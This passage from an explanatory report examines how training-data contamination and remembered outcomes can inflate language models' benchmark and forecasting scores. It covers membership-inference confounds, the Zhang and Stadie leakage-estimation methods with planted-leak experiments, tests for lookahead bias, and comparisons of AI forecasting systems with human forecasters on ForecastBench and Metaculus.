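Zhang and colleagues suspected that models could not connect the questions written by o4-mini with the papers they came from. They tested this on OLMo2-7B-Instruct, a model with public training data, using 40 arXiv papers known to be in that data:

1. They wrote a fill-in-the-blank question and a multi-step question for each paper.
2. They took a sample of 10,000 training documents that included the 40 papers.
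3. For each question, they estimated how much the probability of the answer would change if a given document had counted slightly more in training. Researchers call this the document's influence.
4. They ranked the documents by influence and looked for the source paper.

The source paper ranked first for 31 of the 40 fill-in-the-blank questions and in the top three for all 40. For the multi-step questions, it ranked first for only seven and in the top three for ten.

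This supports the researchers' explanation, but a fill-in-the-blank question contains most of the paper's abstract, so the method may identify the paper from this shared text even if the model did not recall the missing words. A random ranking would put the source paper first only once in 10,000 attempts, so seven out of 40 is far more than chance. This suggests that even the multi-step questions had some connection to what the model had read.

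### What happens when researchers reword the items

LiveCodeBench is a dynamic benchmark of programming problems. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done clearly worse on the problems published after their training cutoffs. Zhang and colleagues had o4-mini rewrite 400 of the benchmark's problems, changing names, settings and test values but keeping the method of solution. For example, a problem about finding two numbers in an array that add up to a target became one about finding two weights with a given total. Scores on the rewritten problems showed no clear fall after the cutoff.

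The researchers conclude that the fall is a fragile sign of contamination. But memorisation could produce this result. If the models had learned solutions to particular texts, rewriting those texts would remove their advantage on the earlier problems, and scores on those problems should drop. Alternatively, o4-mini may have made the later problems easier to understand, in which case scores on the later problems should rise after rewriting.

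Rewording can also make items harder. Xiao and Cheng found that models that had not trained on HellaSwag, a test in which models choose how a passage continues, scored about 21 percentage points lower on a reworded version. They corrected for this by subtracting an uncontaminated model's drop from the drop for each model they tested.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares original and modified versions of 89 programming tasks, so its results do not depend on dates. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the modified ones, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%. Without an uncontaminated model for comparison, it is unclear how much of these drops comes from memorisation and how much from the modified tasks being harder.

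Rewording should matter less for factual questions, because a model that has learned about an event can recognise it in other words. Zhang and colleagues tested this by rewording multiple-choice questions about dated events from Wikipedia while keeping the answer options the same. The table shows the change in accuracy after the cutoff, in percentage points.

| Model | Original questions | Reworded questions |
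|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −7.6 | −5.0 |
| GPT-4 | −1.0 | +2.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.7 | −0.6 |

The fall shrank for two models and reversed for GPT-4, though GPT-4o-mini still scored 5 points lower after its cutoff. Some of these changes may be due to chance. The scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 originally fell only a little, which suggests that these models either had learned about few of the earlier events or could often guess the answer from the options.

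### Changes in topic, style and background knowledge

Some periods produce harder questions than others, whatever the model's cutoff. For example, an election is harder to predict when the candidates are nearly tied. Human forecasts can reveal such differences, as they did for the Metaculus questions.

Out-of-date background knowledge can lower scores even when the model is given the answer. Dai and colleagues gave models the news article containing the answer to each Daily Oracle question, and most were still less accurate on later questions. A failure to recall the answer cannot explain this decline. Dai and colleagues think the models' knowledge of language had become outdated, although the later articles or questions may also have been harder to understand.

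Newer models can also do worse on old text because writing style and topics change. The One Billion Word Benchmark, which tests how well models predict text, uses news from 2011. *No News is Good News* (2021) reports that models trained on more recent web pages predicted this text less well than models trained on older ones. A model's score can therefore fall as the test text gets further from the model's training period, whether the text is older or newer.

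The timing of a fall in scores provides some evidence about its cause. If the questions got harder, all models' scores should fall at the same date, whereas if models were recalling answers, each model's scores should drop at its own cutoff. Background knowledge goes out of date gradually, so the fall it causes should grow with time. These patterns overlap in practice, because training data usually contains less about the last months before the cutoff and the benefit of memory can therefore also fade gradually.

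Comparing models on the same items avoids differences in difficulty, but the models may differ in ability. Xiao and Cheng tried to estimate contamination by comparing models released before a benchmark with models released after it. In a set of 12 models and 11 benchmarks, nine benchmarks had no model old enough to serve as an uncontaminated comparison. In a larger set of 69 models, the few old enough were much weaker than the rest. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, two ways of averaging the same results led to opposite conclusions about whether exposure to the benchmark raised or lowered scores.

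The estimate became stable only when the older and newer models had similar ability. This strengthens the comparison between DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1, which performed about equally well on questions from after both cutoffs.

### When "unseen" texts were merely newer

Research on membership tests shows how easily a difference in dates can look like memorisation. These tests try to determine whether a model was trained on a particular text. Most rely on the probabilities the model assigns to the words, because models tend to be better at predicting text they were trained on.

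Researchers often measure a test's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five such tests on the Pythia models. These models were trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes a separate set of texts held back from training. When these served as the unseen texts, AUC was below 0.6 for every source except computer code. For Wikipedia, the best AUC with the largest model was 0.579.

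The researchers then replaced the unseen Wikipedia texts with articles created from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the training texts. The same test on the same model now had an AUC of 0.796. The model had memorised no more than before, but the new articles had less in common with its training data. Only 14% of their seven-word sequences appeared in that data, compared with more than 30% for the original unseen texts.

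*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that the training texts in such datasets can be told apart from the unseen ones without using the model. In WikiMIA, a popular dataset for these tests, the training texts are Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the unseen ones are from 2023 or later. The best published test identified 43.2% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the unseen ones. At the same error rate, a program that only looked for dates in the text identified 52.3%, and a classifier that counted words identified 94.7%. Such methods beat the best published results on all eight datasets examined.

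Using texts from just before and after the cutoff reduces other differences between them, but even a month can change their wording. Das and colleagues compared arXiv papers from February and March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or "iccvfinalcopy", a term connected with a conference that had a March deadline. Still, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the March papers, a word-based classifier identified only 2.7% of the February ones, so the narrow window had removed most of the differences it could use.

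A narrow window has drawbacks for benchmarks as well as for membership tests. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) points out that such a window provides no guarantee for older texts. It also leaves an evaluator with few items, all from the months when the reported cutoff is least reliable.

Later studies avoided the date problem by matching the texts more carefully. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used versions of the Pythia models saved partway through training. The developers had shuffled the training data, so the texts a saved version had been trained on and those still to come had the same mixture of dates and sources. None of the six tests did significantly better than guessing on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Methods that train many models for comparison can do better, but they require more computation.

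*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark that matches training and unseen texts on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. The best of 18 tests had an average AUC of 0.68 at telling them apart. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the texts, the AUC of some tests changed by as much as 0.42, more than twice the best test's 0.18 advantage over guessing.

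*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) describes a similar weakness in methods for detecting benchmark contamination. One method compares a benchmark with artificial text that the model cannot have seen, but it mostly detects differences between real and artificial writing.

The poor results on matched texts do not show that models remember little of their training data. Developers usually train on most texts about once, but popular benchmark questions may appear in many places on the web. Duan and colleagues found that membership tests became more accurate as a model trained on the same data more times.

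## Can the effect of remembered outcomes be measured?

Testers could correct a backtest score if they knew how much remembered outcomes had improved it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, prove that this amount cannot be determined from the scores alone. They also describe two ways to estimate it with information from outside the backtest, and try both on models with planted leaks and on commercial models.

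The main obstacle is recency, because a model legitimately knows more about questions closer to its training cutoff. A model whose training data ends in April may know who is standing in a May election but not who will stand in one the following year. It will probably forecast the May election better, even though it remembers neither result. Remembered outcomes also raise scores on older questions but not on newer ones, so the two effects look alike in the scores.

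### Five models that could not have remembered the answers

Zhang and Stadie first applied the usual before-and-after comparison to questions whose outcomes the models could not have remembered. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax-M3 on yes-or-no questions from the archive of ForecastBench, a live benchmark. For each model, they kept only questions that had resolved at least 30 days after its reported cutoff, leaving 332 to 767 per model. They measured how far the model's squared error was below that of the crowd forecast, then compared the result for the older half of its questions with the result for the newer half.

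Four of the five models did significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor who treats such a gap as a sign of leakage would have wrongly flagged all four. The exception was MiniMax-M3, which has the latest cutoff and therefore the shortest range of question dates. With every model limited to questions from that shorter period, all the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. If a developer had reported a cutoff that was much too early, that model's gap would probably have stayed larger than the others.

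The researchers plausibly attribute the original gaps to recency, but the experiment does not isolate its effect. The mix of questions may also have changed over the longer periods, or the crowd may have forecast the newer questions better.

### Why adding questions does not help

Let m be a model's average Brier score on questions of a given difficulty and date. Let m₀ be the honest score, which the model would have got using only legitimate information, and let L be the amount by which remembered outcomes lowered it. Then

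m = m₀ − L

Zhang and Stadie assume only that L is never negative before the cutoff and is 0 after it. The inflation is the average of L over the questions from before the cutoff. Testers can observe m but not m₀. A Brier score can't be higher than 1, so m₀ could be anything from m to 1, and the inflation could be anything from

0 to the average of 1 − m

Every value in between is possible. Suppose the honest score is m + t(1 − m), where t is any number from 0 to 1. The inflation is then the average of t(1 − m), and the forecasts and outcomes are the same for every t.

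For example, the models that Li and colleagues tested had an average Brier score of about 0.11 on questions from before their cutoffs. That could be their score with no leakage, or leakage could have lowered it by 0.13 from 0.24. In theory, leakage could have lowered it by as much as 0.89. Adding more questions would make the 0.11 more precise but would not narrow the range of possible leakage.

The top of the range is unrealistic, because a model with an honest score of 1 would have to be certain and wrong every time. A tester could assume that the honest score is no worse than the score for always answering 50%, which would limit the leakage to 0.25 − 0.11 = 0.14. But that range is still too wide for correcting a score, and the assumption can be false, as it was for most of the models that Ye, Dineen and colleagues tested without giving them evidence.

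The theorem applies to anything that testers calculate from the forecasts, outcomes, dates and difficulty of the questions. For example, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* also describes checking whether forecasts are further from 50% on questions from before the cutoff. More recent information could produce that pattern too, since a better-informed forecaster has reason to be more confident.

### How a partial memory changes the score

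A model may have only a vague trace of an outcome, such as a later article that mentions it in passing. Zhang and Stadie assume that memory pulls the forecast part of the way from the honest forecast to the outcome. If h is the honest forecast, y is the outcome (1 or 0) and w is the share of the distance covered, the model's forecast is

(1 − w)h + wy

The remaining error is (1 − w)(h − y). If b₀ = (h − y)² is the honest Brier score, the new score is (1 − w)²b₀, so memory lowers it by

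b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = b₀·w(2 − w)

Suppose the honest forecast is 0.6 and the event happens, so b₀ is 0.16. With w = 0.5, the forecast rises to 0.8 and the score falls to 0.04. Moving the forecast halfway to the outcome therefore lowers the score by 0.12, which is 75% of the possible 0.16 reduction. With w = 0.3, the score would still fall by 51% of that amount.

The gain also depends heavily on how surprising the outcome was. If the honest forecast for an event that happens is 0.95, even perfect memory improves the score by only 0.0025. If the honest forecast is 0.1, moving halfway to the outcome improves it by about 0.61. The number of outcomes a model has seen is a poor guide to the effect on its score, because a few well-publicised surprises can improve it more than hundreds of predictable results.

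For tasks that a model either solves or fails, such as programming problems, suppose the model would solve a problem with probability p₀ without memory. Memory then adds w(1 − p₀) to that probability, so halving w halves the gain.

The formula assumes that memory never makes a forecast less accurate. But a model could confuse two events, or recall an early report that turned out to be false, which would move its forecast away from the outcome.

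### Two ways to estimate the inflation

A method called regression discontinuity can estimate leakage from the change in scores at the cutoff. Recency should change gradually, but remembered outcomes stop at the cutoff. If the average Brier score suddenly gets worse there, the size of the jump estimates the leakage on questions from just before the cutoff.

The method requires an accurate cutoff date and assumes that nothing else changes abruptly on that date. A small jump does not rule out leakage, because training data usually contains little about the last few weeks before the cutoff. The jump also shrinks because some questions that resolve soon after the cutoff were practically decided before it, such as an election with very one-sided polls. To estimate leakage over the whole period before the cutoff, testers would have to assume how the score without leakage changes over time.

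The other method compares the model with a control, a second model that cannot remember the outcomes. Statisticians call it difference-in-differences. The figures here are invented:

| | Brier score before the cutoff | Brier score after the cutoff | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model being tested | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Control | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.04 |

The control had no memory of the outcomes, yet its score worsened by 0.04, so the method attributes the other 0.06 to leakage. The corrected score for the earlier questions is 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.18. Li and colleagues' comparison of DeepSeek-V3.2 with GPT-5.1 uses the same logic.

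The method assumes that without leakage the two models' scores would change by the same amount, even if one model is better than the other. This is difficult to arrange because a control usually needs an earlier cutoff, so it also lacks some of the recent background knowledge that the tested model has legitimately. The method can then count the benefit of that knowledge as leakage. A very weak control is especially misleading, because it may do equally badly on all the questions. Testers can partly check the assumption by comparing how the two models' scores change over a later period in which neither could have seen the outcomes.

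Zhang and Stadie also tried asking each question in several wordings and averaging the forecasts. If memory has pulled forecasts only part of the way to the outcomes, high forecasts will tend to be too low and low forecasts too high. This pattern can reveal leakage but not measure it, and the test misses complete recall because the forecasts then have no error to detect. On real questions, the result depended on how the researchers corrected for the model's overconfidence, so they do not rely on it.

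All these methods measure only remembered outcomes, not novelty in the wider senses. They count any question that resolves after the cutoff as free of leakage, even if a model can answer it from older facts, as with the date of the August 2026 eclipse. A model trained on near-copies of test problems from both before and after its cutoff may score high on both sets, with no jump between them. The methods also assume the model has no search tool, and they do not detect clues in how testers chose or worded the questions.

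### Testing the methods on planted leaks

Nobody outside the developers knows which outcomes a commercial model has seen. Zhang and Stadie therefore created two versions of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, and controlled what each one learned:

1. They chose 988 ForecastBench questions that had resolved before a pretend cutoff in April 2026, leaving out those the original model already answered correctly with confidence.
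2. They had another model write news-style documents stating the outcomes. They randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies.
3. They trained one version on these documents, mixed with about 95 million words and word fragments from Wikipedia. They trained the other on the same material with the outcomes removed.
4. They compared the two versions' Brier scores on the same questions.

On questions not covered by the documents, the scores differed by only 0.003. One copy improved the score by about 0.01, 16 copies by about 0.04 and 64 copies by 0.063. The version that never saw the outcomes also forecast better than the original model, by 0.036 on questions covered by the documents, which is direct evidence that background information helps even without the answer.

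The results mostly fit the formula. With 64 copies, the improvement rose from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions to 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The researchers estimated w from how far the forecasts had moved, then predicted the improvement for each fifth at 16 and 64 copies. Seven of the ten predictions were within the margin of error. For the hardest questions, the formula predicted too large an improvement, because the model's forecasts moved a smaller share of the way to surprising outcomes.

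The jump method found the planted leak at the right date. Within 90 days of the pretend cutoff, the jump was 0.052 for the version exposed to the outcomes and 0.012 for the other. The method found no sign of leakage at a date 120 days earlier.

But the true average improvement was only 0.024, less than half the measured jump. One reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model learned to lean towards "no". This did little harm to its scores on the earlier questions, where "no" was usually right, but lowered its scores on the later ones, where 36% of the answers were "yes". A jump can therefore include side effects of the leaked material as well as the benefit of remembering outcomes.

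The experiment also doesn't show that the jump method is better than the usual comparison. The plain difference between scores before and after the pretend cutoff would have led to the same conclusion, since it was 0.053 for the leaked version and 0.001 for the other.

The same paper reanalyses Hubble, a set of models whose creators inserted benchmark questions and answers into the training text a known number of times. One copy raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, four by 7.5, sixteen by 21 and 256 by 40. These gains appear with far fewer copies than in the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, where ten copies of a mathematics problem barely changed the score. That may be because choosing between given answers requires less exact memory than writing out a solution.

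### What the methods found in commercial models

Zhang and Stadie looked for a jump at the cutoffs of four commercial models, using MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 as controls. A positive number in the table means the model did better before its cutoff. The last column gives the detection limit, the smallest true effect that the test would detect 80% of the time.

| Model | Reported cutoff | Jump | Detection limit |
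|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | March 2025 | −0.009 | 0.077 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | April 2025 | +0.022 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | +0.034 | 0.053 |

None of these jumps is statistically significant. However, the planted leak produced a jump of 0.052, which is below all four limits. The tests could easily have missed a leak of that size, so they are weak evidence that the models' scores are free of leakage.

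The researchers then split the questions at July 2025 and compared five models with GPT-5, whose cutoff predates all the questions. All five did better on the earlier questions, by between 0.006 and 0.060. After subtracting GPT-5's change between the two groups of questions, the estimates ranged from −0.034 to +0.020, and none was significantly positive. The detection limits were between 0.046 and 0.098.

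The estimates depended heavily on the control model. Replacing GPT-5 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the estimate for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 0.020 to 0.055. GPT-5 was also an imperfect control, because the estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 were significantly negative, and remembering outcomes should not normally make forecasts worse. The July 2025 split was another weakness. Qwen's developer gives the cutoff only as 2026, so the model's training data may include outcomes from both before and after the split. If those outcomes improved forecasts equally in both periods, the method would not detect the effect.

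### The signal for GPT-5.5

The one positive result for forecasting came from a cleaner comparison. ForecastBench keeps forecasts that models made before the questions resolved, so they cannot contain remembered outcomes. Zhang and Stadie had GPT-5.5 forecast questions that had already resolved, then compared its scores with those of archived forecasts from two related models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5's advantage was 0.078 larger in the 90 days before its December 2025 cutoff than in the 90 days after (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124).

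The earlier test of GPT-5.5 may have found a smaller jump because the control models had cutoffs in January 2026. These models could have remembered some of the same outcomes, and subtracting their scores would then hide part of the leakage.

The signal persists under several changes to the analysis. It was 0.087 with a window of 60 days on each side and 0.061 with 120 days. When the researchers applied the method to dates with no cutoff, it sometimes gave a significant jump, but never one larger than 0.048.

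Still, only 60 questions fall in the 90 days before the cutoff. The comparison also sets forecasts made afterwards against forecasts made live, and differences in how the models received the questions could have changed over the period. Zhang and Stadie checked for this with DeepSeek-V3.1, which had made both kinds of forecast, and found a jump of 0.031 at the same date. The confidence interval, from −0.019 to 0.328, is too wide to rule the problem out. They call their result for GPT-5.5 "a contamination footprint, not an accusation". It is a good reason to suspect that the model remembered some outcomes, but it is not precise enough to correct the model's backtest scores.

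### A check on programming problems

The researchers also tried the jump method on LiveCodeBench, where other evidence already suggested contamination. They used models with 2025 cutoffs as controls and looked at problems published within 160 days of each date tested. GPT-4o's advantage over the controls was 9.0 percentage points larger before its October 2023 cutoff than after it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the jump at its April 2024 cutoff was 9.5 points. Neither model had a significant jump at any of the five other dates.

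This is good evidence that the method can find leakage in real models, especially for GPT-4o. Claude's jump fell to 7.9 points and was no longer significant after adjusting for problem difficulty.

GPT-5, a newer model, had a significant and puzzling jump of −11.9 points at its cutoff, because the controls did much better relative to GPT-5 on the later problems than on the earlier ones. Zhang and Stadie conclude that the controls were unsuitable for this model. An equally unsuitable set of controls could produce an error of the same size in the other direction, which would look like leakage.

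### Asking a model to recall outcomes by date

Researchers in finance have a more direct test for remembered outcomes. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) studies whether Llama-3.3-70B, whose cutoff is December 2023, can predict share prices from news headlines. A backtest has lookahead bias when it uses information from after the simulated date.

They first gave the model only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down that day. The model could reply "up", "down" or "unknown". Its lookahead propensity is the total probability it assigned to "up" and "down". A value near 1 means the model is very likely to answer "up" or "down", and a value near 0 means it is very likely to reply "unknown".

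In July 2020, for example, the photography company Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs. Its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Given only the company and the date, the model assigned a 99.99% probability to "up".

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, a set of conference slides, give the average propensity for each year:

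| Year | Average lookahead propensity |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.88 |
| 2021 | 0.39 |
| 2022 | 0.18 |
| 2023 | 0.016 |
| 2024 | 0.000 |

Nearly all of the fall came before the cutoff, although the researchers describe it as a collapse at the cutoff. The model almost always answered "unknown" by 2023, which the training data still covers. A test for a jump at December 2023 would therefore probably find little, even if memory greatly improved the model's forecasts for 2020. Testers can ask a model for outcomes from different dates to check whether its memory extends close enough to the cutoff for a jump test to be useful.

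Many of the model's confident answers were probably guesses rather than memories. When the model was certain of "up", the return was on average only 0.26 percentage points higher than when it favoured neither direction, and daily returns in the sample had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. If the model had remembered the direction each time, the difference would have been much larger.

### Does the memory affect the forecasts?

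A model may remember an outcome without using it. Gao and colleagues therefore had Llama rate 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good, neutral or bad for the company's share price. They then estimated how well the ratings predicted the next day's return at different levels of lookahead propensity:

return = a × rating + b × propensity + c × rating × propensity + other factors

If c is positive, the ratings predict returns better when the model also reports remembering the outcome. The estimates were 0.141 for a and 0.162 for c. A one-step higher rating went with a return 0.14 percentage points higher when the propensity was 0, and 0.30 points higher when it was 1. A similar test that used company earnings calls to predict investment spending also gave a positive c, but the evidence was weaker.

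On headlines from 2024, after the cutoff, the ratings still predicted returns, which differed by 0.44 points per step. The model can evidently get useful information from headlines without remembering what happened next. The estimate of c was no longer significant, but the propensity was almost exactly 0 for every company in 2024, so there were no high values to compare with low ones. The result therefore adds little evidence that memory had caused the earlier effect, although the researchers treat it as confirmation.

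Jingyu He (2026), in *Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, points out that a high propensity may simply indicate large companies and periods of crisis, which receive more news coverage. The ratings could predict returns differently in those cases for reasons other than memory. The recall question also differs from the forecasting question. The model may recall an outcome when given the headline but not when given only the date, or it may recall the outcome from the date but not use it when rating the headline.

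The test can even miss a perfect leak. If a model's forecast always equals the actual return, a forecast one point higher goes with a return one point higher. The same is true on average of an unbiased forecast made without remembering the outcome, although its errors are much larger. The coefficient c can therefore be 0 even if the model remembers every return. The June 2026 version of the paper excludes perfect leaks and assumes that the relationship between forecast and return gets stronger as propensity rises, which comes close to assuming what the test is meant to show.

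Jingyu He suggests having the model rate each headline again with the company's identity hidden and comparing the two ratings. If the original rating is closer than the new one to the outcome the model recalls, especially where its propensity is high, that would be more direct evidence that memory influenced the forecast.

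## Do forecasts of events that have not happened yet settle the matter?

In a live test, testers record every forecast before the event. The outcome cannot be in the training data or on a web page, so testers do not need to estimate the effect of remembered outcomes. Nobody can choose questions by their answers either. For these reasons, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, treat accurate live forecasts as a sign of genuine ability.

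But a system can also do well by copying a prediction market, by knowing how often similar events happen, or by luck. None of these requires information from after the forecast, so recording the forecast early does not rule them out.

### How three live tests work

The Forecasting Research Institute releases 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks for its ForecastBench benchmark. Half are market questions from forecasting websites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. A program writes the other half, called dataset questions, by filling templates with regularly updated figures on subjects such as share prices and armed conflict. One example is whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual over a 30-day period.

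The institute keeps two leaderboards. Models on the baseline leaderboard have no tools and do not see market prices. Entrants on the tournament leaderboard can use any method, and the institute gives them each market's price from ten days before the deadline.

Entrants join at different times and answer different questions, so the institute adjusts their Brier scores for difficulty. For a market question on the tournament leaderboard, it subtracts the Brier score of the market's price on the day of the deadline. If an entrant forecasts 70%, the market price is 60% and the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07, which means the entrant beat the market. For dataset questions, the institute estimates difficulty from how all entrants did. It then converts the results to an index on which a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always answers 50% gets 50.

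FutureX also adds new questions continually, but agents are not asked for probabilities on its choice questions. According to *OracleProto*, which reuses old FutureX questions for its backtest, on yes-or-no and single-answer questions an agent gets credit only if it picks the right option. If several options are correct, its score is the F1 of the options it picked. An agent that is 51% sure of the right answer therefore gets the same score as one that is 99% sure.

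Metaculus runs tournaments for AI systems, which it calls bots. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 forecasting questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It then compared the professionals' combined forecast with the combined forecast of the ten best bots. It picked those bots by their results on the other questions, so a bot could not make the team through luck on the 99 shared questions.

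### Where AI systems stand against people

| Test | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, all questions, July 2026 | Superforecasters' answers from July 2024 | No clear difference from the top system, by Cassi AI (p = 0.41) |
| ForecastBench, market questions, August 2026 | The same answers from 2024 | Cassi 76.6, superforecasters 75.6 |
| Metaculus, spring 2026 | Ten professionals on the same questions | Professionals ahead by 1.25 points (p = 0.247) |
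| Metaculus, summer 2026 | Ten professionals on the same questions | Professionals ahead by 0.26 points (p = 0.935) |

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sides were equally accurate, so none of these gaps is good evidence that either side is better.

The ForecastBench comparison is less direct. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and today's systems have answered none of those questions, so the result depends on the difficulty adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters also worked mostly alone, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is reasonable. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters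 on ForecastBench* itself warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and announces a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

Metaculus has people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. The professionals led by 8.9 to 20 points in the four seasons up to mid-2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer lead of 0.26 points, so the bots have improved greatly. That lead and its p-value imply a margin of error of about 6 points in either direction, so one side could still be clearly better. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

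Bots also compete with people in the Metaculus Cup. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) shows a bot called laertes leading the summer cup on 20 August, with bots in five of the top ten places. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) concludes that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. The evidence for "equal" is stronger than the evidence for "beat". Alexander also notes that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Systems that score well on live ordinary questions may not do as well on conditional ones.

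FutureX standings mostly compare AI systems with one another. Wizwand's *Future Prediction on FUTUREX March 2026 Week 3 slice* lists Milkyway first with 60.9 out of 100, followed by MiroFlow with 57.5 and three others scoring between 45 and 48. All five agents used GPT-5.4, so the differences come from how each agent searches and combines evidence, or from chance. The results predate GPT-6.

### Copying the crowd

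In 2025, GPT-4.5 had the best market score of any model on ForecastBench, but Bastani and colleagues found that it had mostly copied the prices in its prompt. Its forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994 and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, calculates what copying is worth. The table gives the index for market questions in August 2026.

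| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Anyone who copies the price on the day of the deadline | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Without the price in the prompt, the baseline models did little better than someone who always answers 50%. Including the price raised their index by more than 16 points, but they would have done better still by copying it unchanged. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no higher than a forecaster who copied the price.

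In a stricter analysis, Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price on the day of the deadline, which is ten days newer than the price in the prompt. It found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market and that none was clearly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. This standard is harsh for a model without search but fair for a system that can look up the latest price.

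Cassi and the superforecasters do beat the market if each is tested alone (p = 0.004 and 0.017). Dominus considers testing them alone fair because other people had already singled them out. That reason holds for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start. But the institute had singled out Cassi because it topped this same leaderboard, partly on the same questions, so its result still needs some correction for luck.

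A bot with web search may find a crowd forecast even if the prompt leaves it out. Metaculus hides its professionals' forecasts, for example, but the bot may still find a Polymarket price for the same event. Removing search also removes the news. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a live test in which one system's Brier score became 3.6 times worse without search, but the test does not separate the benefit of news from that of market prices. Testers could separate the two by allowing news searches while blocking forecasting websites and articles that quote them.

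### What a forecaster can earn from base rates

A base rate is how often an event of a certain kind happens. Suppose a central bank meets every month and leaves its interest rate unchanged 80% of the time. A forecaster who knows nothing else can say 80% before every meeting. The expected Brier score is

0.8 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.032 + 0.128 = 0.16

Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The forecaster's score is much better than that, even though the forecast is the same for months with a rate change and months without one.

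The expected score is lower still for rare events, at 0.0475 for a base rate of 5%. A benchmark with many rare events will therefore produce low Brier scores even if forecasters have no insight into particular cases.

Another common measure, calibration, has the same weakness. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, 10% of the events to which they give a 10% chance actually happen. Paleka and colleagues imagine a papal election with 100 candidates and one question about each. Giving every candidate 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster might give 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. Because one of the five favourites wins, 20% of the events given a 10% chance happen, and this forecaster looks worse calibrated despite knowing more. Their Brier score is better, but only slightly, at 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

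Some live questions are nearly decided when testers ask them, so they do little to separate good forecasters from mediocre ones. In September 2025, for example, ForecastBench asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later. According to Dominus, half of the benchmark's market questions have a price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%. If the true probability is 3%, a forecaster who says 3% has an expected Brier score of 0.029, and one who says 8% has 0.032.

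Testers can reduce this problem by reporting results separately for questions on which the market was uncertain. A single average can mislead in any case. Paleka and colleagues describe a set of 50 even-odds questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the other questions averages 0.125. A forecaster who has no insight into the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even-odds questions averages about 0.10, which is a lower and therefore better score. A user who mainly wants warnings of rare disasters would still be better served by the first forecaster.

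### Many questions, one event

The outcomes of many questions can depend on one event. Suppose a benchmark asks 100 questions about government policy shortly before an election that Party A and Party B are equally likely to win. Each policy has a 90% chance of going ahead if Party A wins and a 10% chance if Party B wins.

An honest forecaster answers 50% to every question and gets 0.25. A gambler assumes that Party A will win and answers 90% every time:

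- If Party A wins, the gambler's expected score is 0.09.
- If Party B wins, it is 0.73.

The gambler's average score over the two outcomes is 0.41, far worse than the honest forecaster's. But the gambler has a 50% chance of finishing first. If two entrants gamble, one on each party, one of them will beat the honest forecaster whoever wins.

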